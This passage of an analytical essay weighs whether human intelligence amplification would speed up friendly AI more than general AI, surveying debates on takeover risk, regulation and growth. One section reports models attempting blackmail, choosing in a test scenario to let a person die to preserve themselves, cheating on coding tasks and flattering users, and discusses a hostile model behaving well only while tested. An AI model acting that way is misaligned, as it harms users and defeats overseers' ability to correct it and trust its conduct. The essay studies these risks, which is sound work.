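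Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go further than Christiano and reject the idea of a single critical try. They are not neutral, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They question whether there is a sharp line between an AI too weak to resist its makers and one strong enough to kill everybody. Their example of a middle case is Microsoft, which no one could easily shut down but which could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in that middle region, where people can observe problems and correct them.

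Barnett and colleagues also compare AI to a society in which parents use genetic engineering for many generations, until their descendants might eventually be able to defeat all unenhanced humans. They think it would be wrong to say that this society had only one try at making the process safe, since it would see many intermediate generations first. People who want enhanced humans to solve alignment seem to need something like this to be true of humans, so they need to explain why it is false of AI.

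A commenter, S.K., lists differences between enhanced people and AI in a point-by-point reply. S.K. argues that a single superintelligent person could not kill everyone else and rebuild civilisation alone. Such people would have to communicate and agree as a group, which AI systems might do better. Enhanced people would also keep most human instincts. These differences are reasonable, but they concern how likely and how bad a failure would be. They don't show that the middle region is missing for AI.

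### Would good behaviour carry over?

Barnett and colleagues cite OpenAI's language models as evidence that correction works. The models became far better at following instructions between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-5 in 2025. Over those years, OpenAI released models, watched what went wrong and patched it, without discovering a key to alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares read the record differently. They think the models' bad conduct is a sign of alien drives beneath a helpful surface, and the online supplement to their book lists examples from that period. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail, and several models chose in an invented scenario to let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely flattering after one update, and some users became deluded or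 suicidal.

Barnett and colleagues reply that such conduct is rare, and that humans also blackmail, cheat and express antisemitism. S.K. finds this less comforting than they do, because if AI systems have human drives, aligning them could be as hard as keeping a nation from embracing Nazism. S.K. adds that nobody had been trying to provoke Grok. An employee had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

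The larger dispute is about what AI systems' good behaviour shows. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use these systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They compare the suspicion to worrying that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office is plotting to poison the staff. This is possible, but they say nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They also argue that a theory that fits friendly and hostile behaviour equally well makes no testable prediction.

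S.K. answers that no model then available could survive without people or take over from them, so a hostile model would have gained nothing by trying. It might also have known when people were testing it. So, unlike the biscuits, good behaviour would be sensible for both a friendly system and a hostile one.

Christiano's essay helps show where each side is right. He thinks a system would find it hard to hide its abilities, because training keeps selecting for systems that do impressive things. He also thinks that, above some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training, since good results preserve their influence. Researchers can therefore expect some warning of a system's abilities but should be much less sure of its motives.

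Will MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, criticised the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for skipping the period he considers crucial, when AI moves from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. He argued that people could align each system during that period with help from the one before. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI that behaves well enough to keep its customers is not aligned in the sense that a superintelligence would have to be. It accepts that slower progress would help, but only as ten years would have helped an alchemist more than one, and it compares a gradual approach to superintelligence to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

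Another part of the reply is that the approach may not be gradual. Christiano did more than almost anyone to popularise the expectation that it will be, yet in 2018 he still put a 30% chance on a sudden jump. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI progress in mathematics, which he later did. That weakens the case for learning by correction, though a mathematics result is indirect evidence about how much warning people will get of a dangerous system.

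MacAskill answered in the comments that he was not complacent. He gave 1% to 40% as an example range for the risk of an AI takeover, and wanted people to try many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow development. He could not see how anyone could be confident that all of this work would not be enough, even with extra time. Another commenter asked how anyone could be confident that it would be.

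For a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence, the second question seems the right one, because a small chance of extinction is reason enough for caution. But anyone who claims that unenhanced people could never succeed needs to answer MacAskill, and to go further than he asked by ruling out methods that nobody has thought of yet. Showing that the present methods fail would not be enough, since the alchemists' methods for making gold all failed and physicists with ordinary human brains later found one that worked.

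### What slow progress shows

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. Twenty-five years later, nobody has a method that researchers generally accept as good enough for a superintelligence. This might look like evidence that the problem is beyond human ability.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky reads too much into the failures he has seen firsthand. He argues that society had spent "very little total effort" on the problem by 2022, and that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. For instance, MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, but Christiano considers this only weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

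As a rough illustration with an invented headcount, if an average of 200 people had worked on alignment full time since 2001, which is generous for the early years, they would have put in 5,000 person-years. ATLAS, one of the two collaborations that discovered the Higgs boson at the CERN laboratory, has about 3,000 scientific authors, who would match that total in less than two years of full-time work.

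Headcount may be the wrong measure if progress on friendly AI is limited by ideas. A few gifted people founded quantum mechanics, and a thousand ordinary physicists might not have done it any sooner. In that case, though, the evidence from alignment is the failures of a few gifted people, which is a small sample. Christiano also thinks many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on its key difficulties, because researchers drift towards tractable problems. Soares has made much the same complaint. If they are right, most of those person-years did not meet Muehlhauser's condition that people work on the right problems.

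Muehlhauser's estimate and the impossibility claim both predict no solution by 2026, so 25 years of failure give no reason to prefer one over the other. The failure does count against the expectation of quick success. Someone who thought in 2001 that researchers had a 5% chance of solving the problem each year would have expected only a 28% chance of no solution by now. The failure therefore multiplies the odds of the impossibility claim against that view by about 3.6, and it does the same for the view that ordinary people need another century.

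## Would amplification speed up friendly AI more than AI in general?

Amplification could speed up friendly AI more than AI in general whether or not ordinary people would eventually build friendly AI by themselves. Amplification makes people better at thinking, so it shortens the parts of a project that are limited by a lack of good ideas. It does much less for the parts limited by chip factories, power stations, experiments or money. If friendly AI needs more years of work on ideas than AI in general does, amplification should bring it forward by more years, though not necessarily by enough for it to arrive first.

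### Counting the idea-bound years

As an invented example, suppose friendly AI needs 60 years of idea-bound work and 10 years of other work, while general AI needs 10 years of idea-bound work and 20 years of other work. Amplification divides the idea-bound years by *s*, so *s* = 2 means good ideas arrive twice as fast. Friendly AI then takes 60/*s* + 10 years, and general AI takes 10/*s* + 20 years.

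| *s* | Years to friendly AI | Years to general AI | Friendly AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no amplification) | 70 | 30 | 40 years later |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 15 years later |
| 5 | 22 | 22 | at the same time |
| 10 | 16 | 21 | 5 years earlier |

Doubling the flow of ideas brings friendly AI forward by 30 years and general AI by only 5, but general AI still arrives first. The order changes only when *s* is above 5, which would be hard to achieve because the whole field would have to do more than five years' worth of ordinary thinking each year. A few enhanced researchers among thousands of ordinary ones might not raise *s* much, unless those few supplied most of the important ideas.

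If amplification makes idea-bound work *s* times faster, a project saves a fraction (1 − 1/*s*) of its idea-bound years. Whether amplification speeds up friendly AI more than AI in general therefore depends on the number of idea-bound years in each, not on their share of the work. A ten-year project that consists entirely of thinking can't save more than ten years.

Whether friendly AI can overtake general AI also depends on how much other work each needs. Suppose general AI is still 30 years away, but 25 of those years are idea-bound and 5 are other work. At *s* = 2 it arrives in 17.5 years, and friendly AI in 40. The gap shrinks from 40 years to 22.5, so the relative speed-up claim is true. But friendly AI can never come first, because even if the idea-bound work took no time, friendly AI would still need ten years of other work and general AI only five.

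### Why friendly AI may need more ideas

TsviBT gives two reasons why trial and error might not lead to friendly AI, and these are also the main reasons to expect friendly AI to have more idea-bound years. One is that good outcomes take more knowledge than bad ones. He thinks good outcomes are narrow targets, because most changes to a body or a mind make it worse. An aspiring surgeon with a knife and a patient can already do something that looks like surgery, but to help the patient, they must also know where and how to cut, what to do after the cut, and how to care for the patient afterwards.

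The other is that nobody could learn from a fatal failure, so experiments can't replace theory for the final step. TsviBT applies the same reasoning to government: a country has one government, which changes slowly, so nobody can try a hundred constitutions to see which brings a century of prosperity.

These reasons make it plausible that friendly AI has more idea-bound work left, but we can't infer from them how much more. Christiano expects researchers to learn much from experiments on weaker systems. If he is right, some of the 60 idea-bound years in the example are years of experiments. Suppose friendly AI instead needs 20 idea-bound years and 50 years of other work. At *s* = 2 it takes 60 years, and general AI still takes 25, so the gap shrinks only from 40 years to 35. People who are optimistic about learning from experiments should therefore expect amplification to save less time,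 even if they also think friendly AI is easier to build.

Amplification might also change the kind of general AI that people build. Carl Shulman suggested the last item on the list in Muehlhauser's 2013 post, that designers' understanding may come to matter more relative to hardware. For example, suppose one route to general AI relies on computing power and takes 10 idea-bound years plus 20 others, while another relies on understanding and takes 50 idea-bound years plus 5 others. Without amplification, the computing route is 25 years faster. At *s* = 4, the understanding route takes 17.5 years and the computing route 22.5. General AI then arrives 12.5 years sooner than it would without amplification, but its makers know more about how it works, which might help them control its goals.

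Muehlhauser thought Shulman was right but doubted that the effect would be big enough to change the final outcome. Another difficulty is that a clever idea for building AI may not help anyone understand the AI's goals. Most language models now use the Transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, but its inventors couldn't tell from the design what a system trained with it would try to do.

### Red and Blue research

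*HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay by TsviBT, lists reasons that amplification might increase the danger from AI. He says he considers many of them false or badly weighted, although some worry him.

TsviBT places capabilities research on a rough spectrum from Red to Blue. In Red research, companies take ideas that already work fairly well and apply them in enormous training runs, with a great deal of money and publicity. In Blue research, people look for new ideas about how to build a mind, often without knowing whether those ideas will prove useful. He thinks Red research is more likely to set off runaway self-improvement at any given time, but that Blue research contributes more to general AI in the long run.

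Blue research is idea-bound too, so TsviBT would expect amplification to speed it up more than most kinds of research. Progress in Blue research might even speed up further progress, because many Blue researchers work in small, isolated groups, and a few difficult new ideas might allow those groups to combine their efforts. Far more people do Blue research than alignment research, so the gain from combining could be larger than in alignment.

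Governments would also find Blue research harder to stop. They can detect a large data centre by its energy use, heat and chips, but people can do Blue research on ordinary computers and in conversation. A halt might therefore stop the Red research that amplification speeds up least, while enhanced people kept progressing towards general AI through Blue research.

Red research gains less directly from amplification, because new ideas are not its main constraint. It could gain indirectly, since it has the money and status to attract able people, and each success brings in more investment. Red developers might also hurry because they feared that enhanced people would replace or stop them. They could start hurrying years before any enhanced researcher started work.

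In the worked example, general AI looks like a product of Red research if it needs 10 idea-bound years and 20 other years, and like a product of Blue research if it needs 25 idea-bound years and 5 others. Amplification narrows friendly AI's gap with general AI in both cases, but it can put friendly AI ahead only in the Red case.

### How much AI progress comes from ideas?

Several recent studies try to separate how much of AI progress comes from computing power and how much comes from better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, varied with training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), release date and developer.

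Among the most capable models, computing power explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. The computing power used to train the top models grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods that spread across the field made computing power only 7.5 times as effective. Methods mattered more for smaller models. Major developers cut the computing power they needed to reach one fairly low score by a factor of 50.

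This is some evidence for relative speed-up, because smarter researchers would not speed up frontier progress very much if it comes mostly from buying more computing power. But the data begin in late 2022, when Transformers were already standard, so the study could not measure how much the switch to Transformers contributed.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied a longer period, from 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without certain improvements to measure how much computing each one saved. At small scale, the improvements they tested together reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Extrapolating to the computing used by a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated a reduction of about 3,360-fold.

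Two changes account for most of that. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with an early form of the Transformer saved a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training text saved another factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply. Both savings grow as developers use more computing power.

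On this account, just a few ideas made years of spending on computers far more productive. If general AI needs another idea as important as the Transformer, much of the remaining work could be limited by ideas, even though most of the money goes on hardware. Enhanced researchers might find that idea much sooner.

The exact figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by 2023 standards. If the saving from Transformers stops growing at some larger scale, the factor of 352 is too high.

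Gundlach and colleagues' results also give some reason to worry less about Blue research. An idea that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. They conclude that limits on computing power could keep researchers from discovering such ideas as well as from using them. A halt on large training runs would then slow Blue research too, unless enhanced researchers could recognise the best ideas from theory alone.

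Better data may matter as much as better algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates nearer three- or fourfold. Ho attributes much of the fall to better training data, and notes that AI systems improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Choosing and making good data takes some ingenuity, but leading companies also spend billions of dollars on it. Amplification would help with the ingenuity more than with the expense.

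Research budgets are another rough guide to how much a field depends on people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat AI research effort as a combination of human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI assistants. They weight each input by its share of spending, so if researchers account for a third of the budget, a 1% increase in their number raises research effort by a third of 1%.

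One cited study found that researchers' pay makes up roughly a third of the cost of training models. If amplification had the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, and this share stayed constant, research effort would rise by about 26%. An alignment group that does theoretical work and spends 90% of its budget on pay would gain about 87%. This favours friendly AI, but alignment researchers who study large models also need a lot of computing power, so their gain would be closer to that of capabilities researchers.

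The budget calculation may also underestimate the effect of amplification in both fields, because an enhanced researcher might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have. No one knows how far better thinking can replace experiments, either. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour substitutes for the computing used in experiments was inconclusive.

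These findings create a dilemma for supporters of amplification. If developers can reach general AI by scaling up present methods, amplification would help friendly AI far more than general AI, but general AI might arrive before anyone has been enhanced. If present methods are not enough, there may be more time for amplification, but enhanced people would be good at finding the very ideas that general AI still lacks.

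### Does alignment make good use of extra ability?

The worked example gives both fields the same value of *s*. One argument in TsviBT's second essay is that alignment would gain less from each additional able person.

Capabilities researchers can see what existing systems fail to do, try many fixes, and find out which work. Alignment researchers mostly lack access to the systems in which the most important problems would appear. Ideas about capabilities also combine well. For example, developers can use a new training method with many network designs and datasets. An idea in alignment is more often a reason why some kind of solution can't work.

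TsviBT compares alignment to P versus NP, an open question in computer science about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers have proved that whole classes of strategies cannot settle it, and anyone who doesn't know those results is likely to waste time on a strategy they rule out. If alignment is similar, newcomers have a lot to learn before they can help, and the work is hard to divide among many people. TsviBT is not certain that the comparison is accurate.

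Enhanced people would also make progress in computer hardware, neuroscience and mathematics, which might widen the difference. TsviBT suggests that such progress is more likely to help someone build a mind of any kind than a safe one. Better hardware would also shorten some of the 20 years of other work that general AI needs in the example.

In the original example, though, the relative speed-up claim fails only if alignment research benefits very little from extra ability. Amplification can save general AI at most 10 years, because only 10 of its years are idea-bound. It saves friendly AI more than that if ideas for friendly AI arrive just over 20% faster, however much faster the ideas for general AI arrive. If general AI instead has 25 idea-bound years and amplification triples its flow of ideas, friendly AI needs a speed-up of about 39% to save more years.

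Some of TsviBT's points also seem to be reasons to make researchers smarter rather than hire more of them. If people can't divide a problem among themselves, a larger team doesn't help much, but smarter members might. TsviBT suggests something similar, that alignment gains most from additional people who are extremely smart, whereas capabilities research also gains from people only somewhat smarter than usual.

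### If friendly AI needs everything general AI needs

So far, friendly AI and general AI have been treated as separate projects, but anyone who builds a friendly AI has also built a general one. Suppose friendly AI needs everything that general AI needs, plus 40 more idea-bound years. General AI then takes 10/*s* + 20 years, as before, and friendly AI takes 50/*s* + 20. That is 30 and 70 years without amplification, 25 and 45 at *s* = 2, and 21 and 25 at *s* = 10.

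Friendly AI now cannot come first, no matter how large *s* is. Amplification can only shorten the halt the world would need, from 40 years to 40/*s* years.

TsviBT includes a similar argument under the heading "Alignment loses the race anyway". Building an aligned AI powerful enough to stop anyone from building an unaligned one would probably require advances that an unaligned AI also requires, so somebody else could use those advances first. Amplification would speed up the whole sequence without changing its order, so alignment would still lose even if both fields sped up equally.

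Without a halt, amplification at *s* = 2 would only bring general AI forward from 30 years to 25, but with a halt, it could decide the outcome. If governments could maintain a halt for at most 25 years, ordinary researchers would run out of time, but enhanced researchers would finish if *s* were at least 1.6. With a 50-year halt, ordinary researchers would finish too. In this version of the example, then, amplification makes the difference only if a halt can last fairly long, but not as long as ordinary researchers would need.

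A shorter gap might also make people more willing to wait. A developer who skips the extra work gets a powerful AI 40 years sooner without amplification, but only 10 years sooner at *s* = 4. A participant in the 2011 discussion of Wei Dai's post argued that smarter people would see less difference in difficulty between friendly and unfriendly AI, and so would be less tempted to neglect safety to save effort. However, 10 years would still be an enormous lead for a company with competitors.

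The example also assumes that researchers can begin the extra 40 years of work only after finishing everything else. If they could do all of it in advance, friendly AI could be ready at the same time as general AI whenever *s* was at least 1.5. That might be good enough if the leading developers were willing to use the safe design. TsviBT claims that the most important problems appear only in actual general AI, which suggests researchers can't do much of the work in advance, but Christiano thinks they can learn from weaker systems.

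### Why a small enhancement might make things worse

We can put numbers on Wei Dai's upside-down U, in which the risk of accidentally building unfriendly AI rises and then falls as the builders become more capable. This risk is the chance that they build a powerful AI, multiplied by the chance that its goals are wrong if they do.

The percentages in this table are invented:

| Builders | Chance of building a powerful AI | Chance that its goals are wrong | Overall chance of unfriendly AI | Overall chance of friendly AI |
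|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced | 20% | 95% | 19% | 1% |
| Slightly enhanced | 60% | 80% | 48% | 12% |
| Strongly enhanced | 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 85.5% |

A slight enhancement raises the builders' chance of producing a friendly AI from 1% to 12%, but it also raises their chance of producing an unfriendly one from 19% to 48%. Whether to accept that trade depends on what other developers are doing. If somebody else is about to build unfriendly AI anyway, the added risk matters little, and the higher chance of success makes the trade worthwhile. But if a halt is holding and nobody else is close, the slightly enhanced builders would do better to wait for more capable people than to take a 48% chance of disaster.

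TsviBT's point about somewhat smarter people adds to the concern, because a modest enhancement could give capabilities research many more useful workers while producing few people able to make progress on alignment. By this reasoning, the safest kind of amplification would produce extremely able people without a long period of small gains first.

When Wei Dai was writing in 2011, ordinary researchers seemed a long way from building a powerful AI. They now have much more computing power and knowledge, so people of the same intelligence can build far more capable systems. Suppose that unenhanced builders now have a 90% chance of building a powerful AI instead of 20%, and that a slight enhancement would raise this to 95%. If their chance of getting its goals wrong is still 95% without the enhancement and 80% with it, the enhancement would reduce their overall risk of building an unfriendly AI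 from 85.5% to 76%. A small enhancement is dangerous mainly when it lets people build something they could not have built before, and that becomes less likely as unenhanced researchers get closer to general AI.

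## What happens if everyone gets access to amplification?

Friendly AI would gain most from amplification if only friendly-AI researchers could use it. Muehlhauser listed that option in 2013 and thought it looked very hard to achieve. If everyone has access, enhanced people will also go into business, government and every other science, and their work there could affect how AI turns out as much as their work in AI or friendly-AI research.

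### Keeping amplification secret

Muehlhauser could imagine one exception, a powerful technique that gave its users a 10% chance of cancer. Some people devoted to friendly AI might use it anyway, while AI researchers in general would not. One commenter thought this might apply more widely, because early techniques will probably be risky and committed altruists will be more willing to try them. Another wondered whether such committed people were already taking the drugs said to give a moderate benefit without significant side effects, which would be a much smaller sacrifice.

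The exception depends on the people most worried about AI also being the most willing to risk their health, which may not be the case. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer within twenty years has less reason to fear getting it, and an AI company could pay its researchers well for taking the risk.

Restricting access is even harder with embryo selection, because the enhanced person is a child who will choose a career two decades later. One of Muehlhauser's readers suggested that MIRI could pay for the procedure as an employee benefit and the parents could raise their children to care about friendly AI, but children often don't take up their parents' causes.

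Another reader objected to secrecy itself because they thought it rarely works as intended and is too easily undone. Maintaining it also distracts a project from its goals, drives participants away and worsens power struggles among its leaders. Soviet agents passed details of the bomb to Moscow even though the Manhattan Project was protected by a wartime government's security.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes open access for practical and ethical reasons. TsviBT doesn't think that inventors must always share a working method at once, but he sees a strong moral reason to share it and thinks withholding it would cause a lot of justified conflict. The case is strongest for reprogenetics, because parents already use it to reduce their children's risk of disease. Once the expensive early stages are over, society has a strong interest in making it available to everyone. This assumption also makes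 for a stricter test of his position, since he can't count on only well-meaning people being enhanced.

TsviBT also gives a safety reason for wide access. If only a few people have a technology that makes them more powerful, he argues, a reckless minority may capture it and escape regulation, or the people who have it may become reckless.

The number of people who use the technology also affects how many exceptional researchers it produces. If IQ scores follow a normal curve and every child in a generation gains 15 points, the share of people above 130 rises sevenfold, from 2.3% to 16%, and the share above 160 rises about 43-fold. If only one child in a hundred gains the 15 points, the share above 160 rises by about 40%. Open access to a modest method could therefore produce many extremely able people, but nobody could direct them towards alignment.

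### Is faster economic growth bad for friendly AI?

Powerful amplification would probably speed up the economy and science in general. Of his five considerations, Muehlhauser thought the most important were this one and the worry that people lack the philosophical skill to build friendly AI. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that a world with slower growth has a better chance.

Yudkowsky (2013) had given the main argument for that view a few months before, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*. He expected friendly AI to need a long series of insights, each building on the last, so extra researchers would not shorten the work much. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to assemble from pieces that many groups could develop at the same time, and it would probably benefit more from computing power. A richer world has more researchers and computers, so it would speed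 up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. Yudkowsky wanted the deadline to fall in 2055 instead of 2035. He did not propose trying to slow the world economy, which he thought would have very little effect and could be risky.

He also argued that although growth might bring amplification sooner, it would bring unfriendly AI sooner too, so researchers might do less work on friendly AI before amplification arrived and have less time to use amplification afterwards.

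Wei Dai illustrated the argument in a comment with a numerical example, in which unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000. Researchers do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. If the economy never grows, somebody finishes an unfriendly AI in 100 years. If the economy and both kinds of research grow by 5% a year, it takes about 35 years.

In this example, friendly AI researchers have done 100 of their 2,000 units by the deadline with or without economic growth, but growth leaves less time for something else to improve their chances. Yudkowsky suggested the movement of people worried about AI, which was growing faster than the economy. If that movement adds a further 10% a year to work on friendly AI, whatever the economy does, researchers in an economy without growth finish in year 56, well before the deadline. With 5% economic growth, they have done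 little more than half the work by the deadline.

This result assumes that the movement's growth doesn't depend on how rich the world is. If a richer world would make the movement grow faster, slow economic growth has less of an advantage. The commenter who raised this point did not know how anyone could measure the effect.

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thought Yudkowsky had the effect of economic growth on parallel work backwards. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), she points out that if the population stays roughly constant, growth lets each person do more in a lifetime. For example, researchers with self-driving cars can think instead of watching the traffic, so they get further before a newcomer has to start from scratch. That helps projects that need a long series of insights.

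Grace's argument seems to fit amplification better than it fits growth, because amplification directly increases how much one person can work out. But the extra wealth could still attract more researchers and buy more computers for AI, as Yudkowsky feared, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

### The case for speeding up

Christiano thought Yudkowsky's argument depended on too many assumptions. The first is that whether AI is friendly mainly determines how good the future is. The second is that AI will come fairly soon, with relevant work already under way. The third is that success depends mainly on a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable, and the fourth is that the main difficulty is having to develop this theory step by step. The fifth is that a small boost to the economy noticeably changes how much AI work people do in parallel. Christiano gave each assumption at most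 an even chance of being true, and all five together less than 1%.

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. He thought the timing of AI was irrelevant, combined the two premises about theory, and gave each remaining premise odds of at least 2 to 1. Multiplying his estimates gives the argument roughly a 50–65% chance of being right. The two men disagreed widely about the premises, and neither had data.

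Christiano argued that growth speeds up the things people are trying to do more than the things they are trying to avoid. Education, science and government improve faster, while ageing and natural disasters don't speed up, and wars and accidents speed up less than the economy does. A fast-growing world would therefore have fewer wars before it reached general AI.

Yudkowsky asked for a specific example of how this would help. Christiano imagined someone deciding whether to run an AI and correctly choosing to delay. Yudkowsky replied that faster growth would bring that person to the decision sooner, with less time for theory. Christiano's case relies on the untested premise that better education and government lead to better decisions about AI. Yudkowsky doubted it, partly because he had found so much "jaw-dropping stupidity" in history books.

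Christiano doesn't think that progress in general matters very much in the long run, though. He has argued elsewhere that it speeds up the creation of problems almost as much as their solution. If people in 1800 had suddenly been given the world of 1900, he argues, the next century would have been more pleasant, but later events would have been much the same, just a hundred years early. He thinks the balance between different kinds of progress matters far more, so he considers better decision-making and "(probably) intelligence" more important than other gains in productivity. A person can therefore expect little long-run benefit from economic growth and still support amplification.

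The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the same problem in chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If cognitive enhancement sped up everything by the same factor, history would take the same course in less time. Whether enhancement helps therefore depends on what it speeds up less than the rest. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which continue as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which people take once, when they make a particular transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, and the creation of superintelligence is a step risk. Faster progress reduces the total state risk, but it may also leave less time to prepare for the step.

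Suppose superintelligence is 50 years away and carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year until then. Halving the wait cuts the total risk from 4.9% to 2.5% for those other dangers. That is worthwhile only if the lost preparation time leaves the risk from superintelligence below about 32%. If the other dangers carry a risk of 1% a year, halving the wait is worthwhile even if the risk from superintelligence rises to 45%.

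Bostrom thinks the state risks are low compared with the step risk from AI, which is a reason not to hurry. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports an objection by Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that may explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. If most civilisations die out before they can build AI, waiting may be more dangerous than it looks.

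Amplification might also lower the step risk, if enhanced people have better foresight about a transition that leaves little room for trial and error. But it could create another danger, because enhancement could itself lead to superintelligence. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of arguments from the book, includes this objection to the claim that cognitive enhancement prepares people for superintelligence.

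*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the case for speed. It adds up the risk of catastrophe over all future time to get a total, *X*, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is *e*^(−*X*). If the risk in any year depends only on the level of technology, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, so *X* falls. If *X* was already infinite, a brief acceleration makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain either way.

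But if each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, as with Bostrom's step risks, developing it sooner doesn't change the chance of surviving it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that speeding up technology can be disastrous when protection against it doesn't speed up too. In one of their examples, the risk each year is the level of technology multiplied by a vulnerability that falls over time as (1 + *t*)^(−2). If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, *X* is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, *X* is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

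Amplification would be an unbalanced acceleration because it would speed up thinking more than anything else. To apply these models to it, we would need to know whether protection against AI depends mostly on thinking, as developing a theory of alignment might, or on activities like diplomacy, which faster thinking would speed up less.

Economic growth may be a poor guide to the pace of AI research. One of Yudkowsky's commenters pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy but greatly speed up research with military uses. People who want more time can also try to slow AI research itself. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing that research.

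### Would abundance make people want general AI less?

People mostly justify building general AI by what it would provide, such as cures for diseases, longer lives, cheap energy and new science. TsviBT argues that if millions of geniuses were already providing these things, there would be less reason to gamble on AI, and its developers would find it harder to defend their work. A richer society would also have more resources to monitor AI research and negotiate treaties, and its wealth would let people care more about the long term. As evidence, he cites the centuries-long trend towards better health, more leisure, less war and more generous welfare, which he thinks material abundance may have caused.

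But the same trend also produced the AI industry, and the richest countries lead it. Yudkowsky observed in his exchange with Christiano that plenty of wealthy people and friendly nations already existed and still did not support the policies he favoured. A company can also want general AI because it fears that a competitor will build it first, and a cure for cancer would not remove that fear. Abundance helps only if people want general AI mainly for its products and want those products less as they get richer.

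Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect richer societies to be more careful. "Safety is a luxury," they write, because as people get richer, they gain less from a little more consumption and have more to lose if they die. In their model, a society chooses how much of its possible consumption to give up for safety. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the fraction of possible consumption that people keep. If technology doubles and people halve that fraction, they consume as much as before and the risk falls by half. The yearly risk can therefore rise while a society is fairly poor and fall once it is rich.

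This requires someone who understands the risk and can make everyone pay to reduce it. If AI companies compete without effective regulation, no one can make that choice for the whole society. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough.

One of Muehlhauser's commenters suggested that amplification might make AI research a bad investment. If it is easier to improve people than machines, investors might prefer to improve people, and AI might never overtake them. Another commenter replied that this doesn't matter much, because an AI needs only a fixed level of ability to begin improving itself, however clever humans have become. The first commenter's idea also requires investors to prefer a technology that may take decades to pay off. Even if they did, they could invest in both.

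### Regulators may fall behind

TsviBT argues in his first essay that wide access to amplification would make regulation stronger. He thinks most people don't want anyone to build general AI, and that strong majorities usually restrain the few who break with them. If everyone becomes more capable, the majority becomes better at restraining that minority.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons to doubt that the majority would keep up. Ideas matter more in research than in regulation. Regulation takes a lot of routine work explaining the danger, and politicians and the public need time to understand it and negotiate a response while lobbyists try to stop them. Few people alive today would receive much enhancement, so most people wouldn't do any of this faster, while the researchers they were trying to regulate could be getting steadily more capable. With embryo selection, the difference in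 age would make this worse, because someone enhanced this way could be doing AI research at 25, while the average US senator is over 60.

Regulation may also fail abruptly, as TsviBT thinks it can with tax evasion and media piracy. Suppose a government limits training runs to a hundredth of the computing power a dangerous AI would need, and better methods cut that amount to a third every year. The limit works for about four years. If amplification doubles the rate of progress in methods, so that the amount falls to a ninth every year, the limit works for only about two. The government could keep tightening the limit, but eventually it would have to restrict ordinary computers.

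Amplification could also weaken regulators by starting new conflicts. Countries that disagreed about enhancing children might find it harder to agree on AI, and people without enhanced children might feel they no longer had a say in the future. If a government thought a rival was enhancing its own people and refusing to share the method, it might hurry to build general AI first.

The two essays disagree mainly about what limits regulation. If governments fail to control AI because nobody has thought of a workable treaty or a reliable way to detect secret projects, enhanced people could help a great deal. If governments fail because companies lobby successfully or voters care more about other things, a cleverer treaty might make little difference. TsviBT replies in the first essay that persuading people and improving institutions are also difficult intellectual problems. That is plausible,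 but someone would still have to solve those problems before AI research got out of control.

### The reversal test

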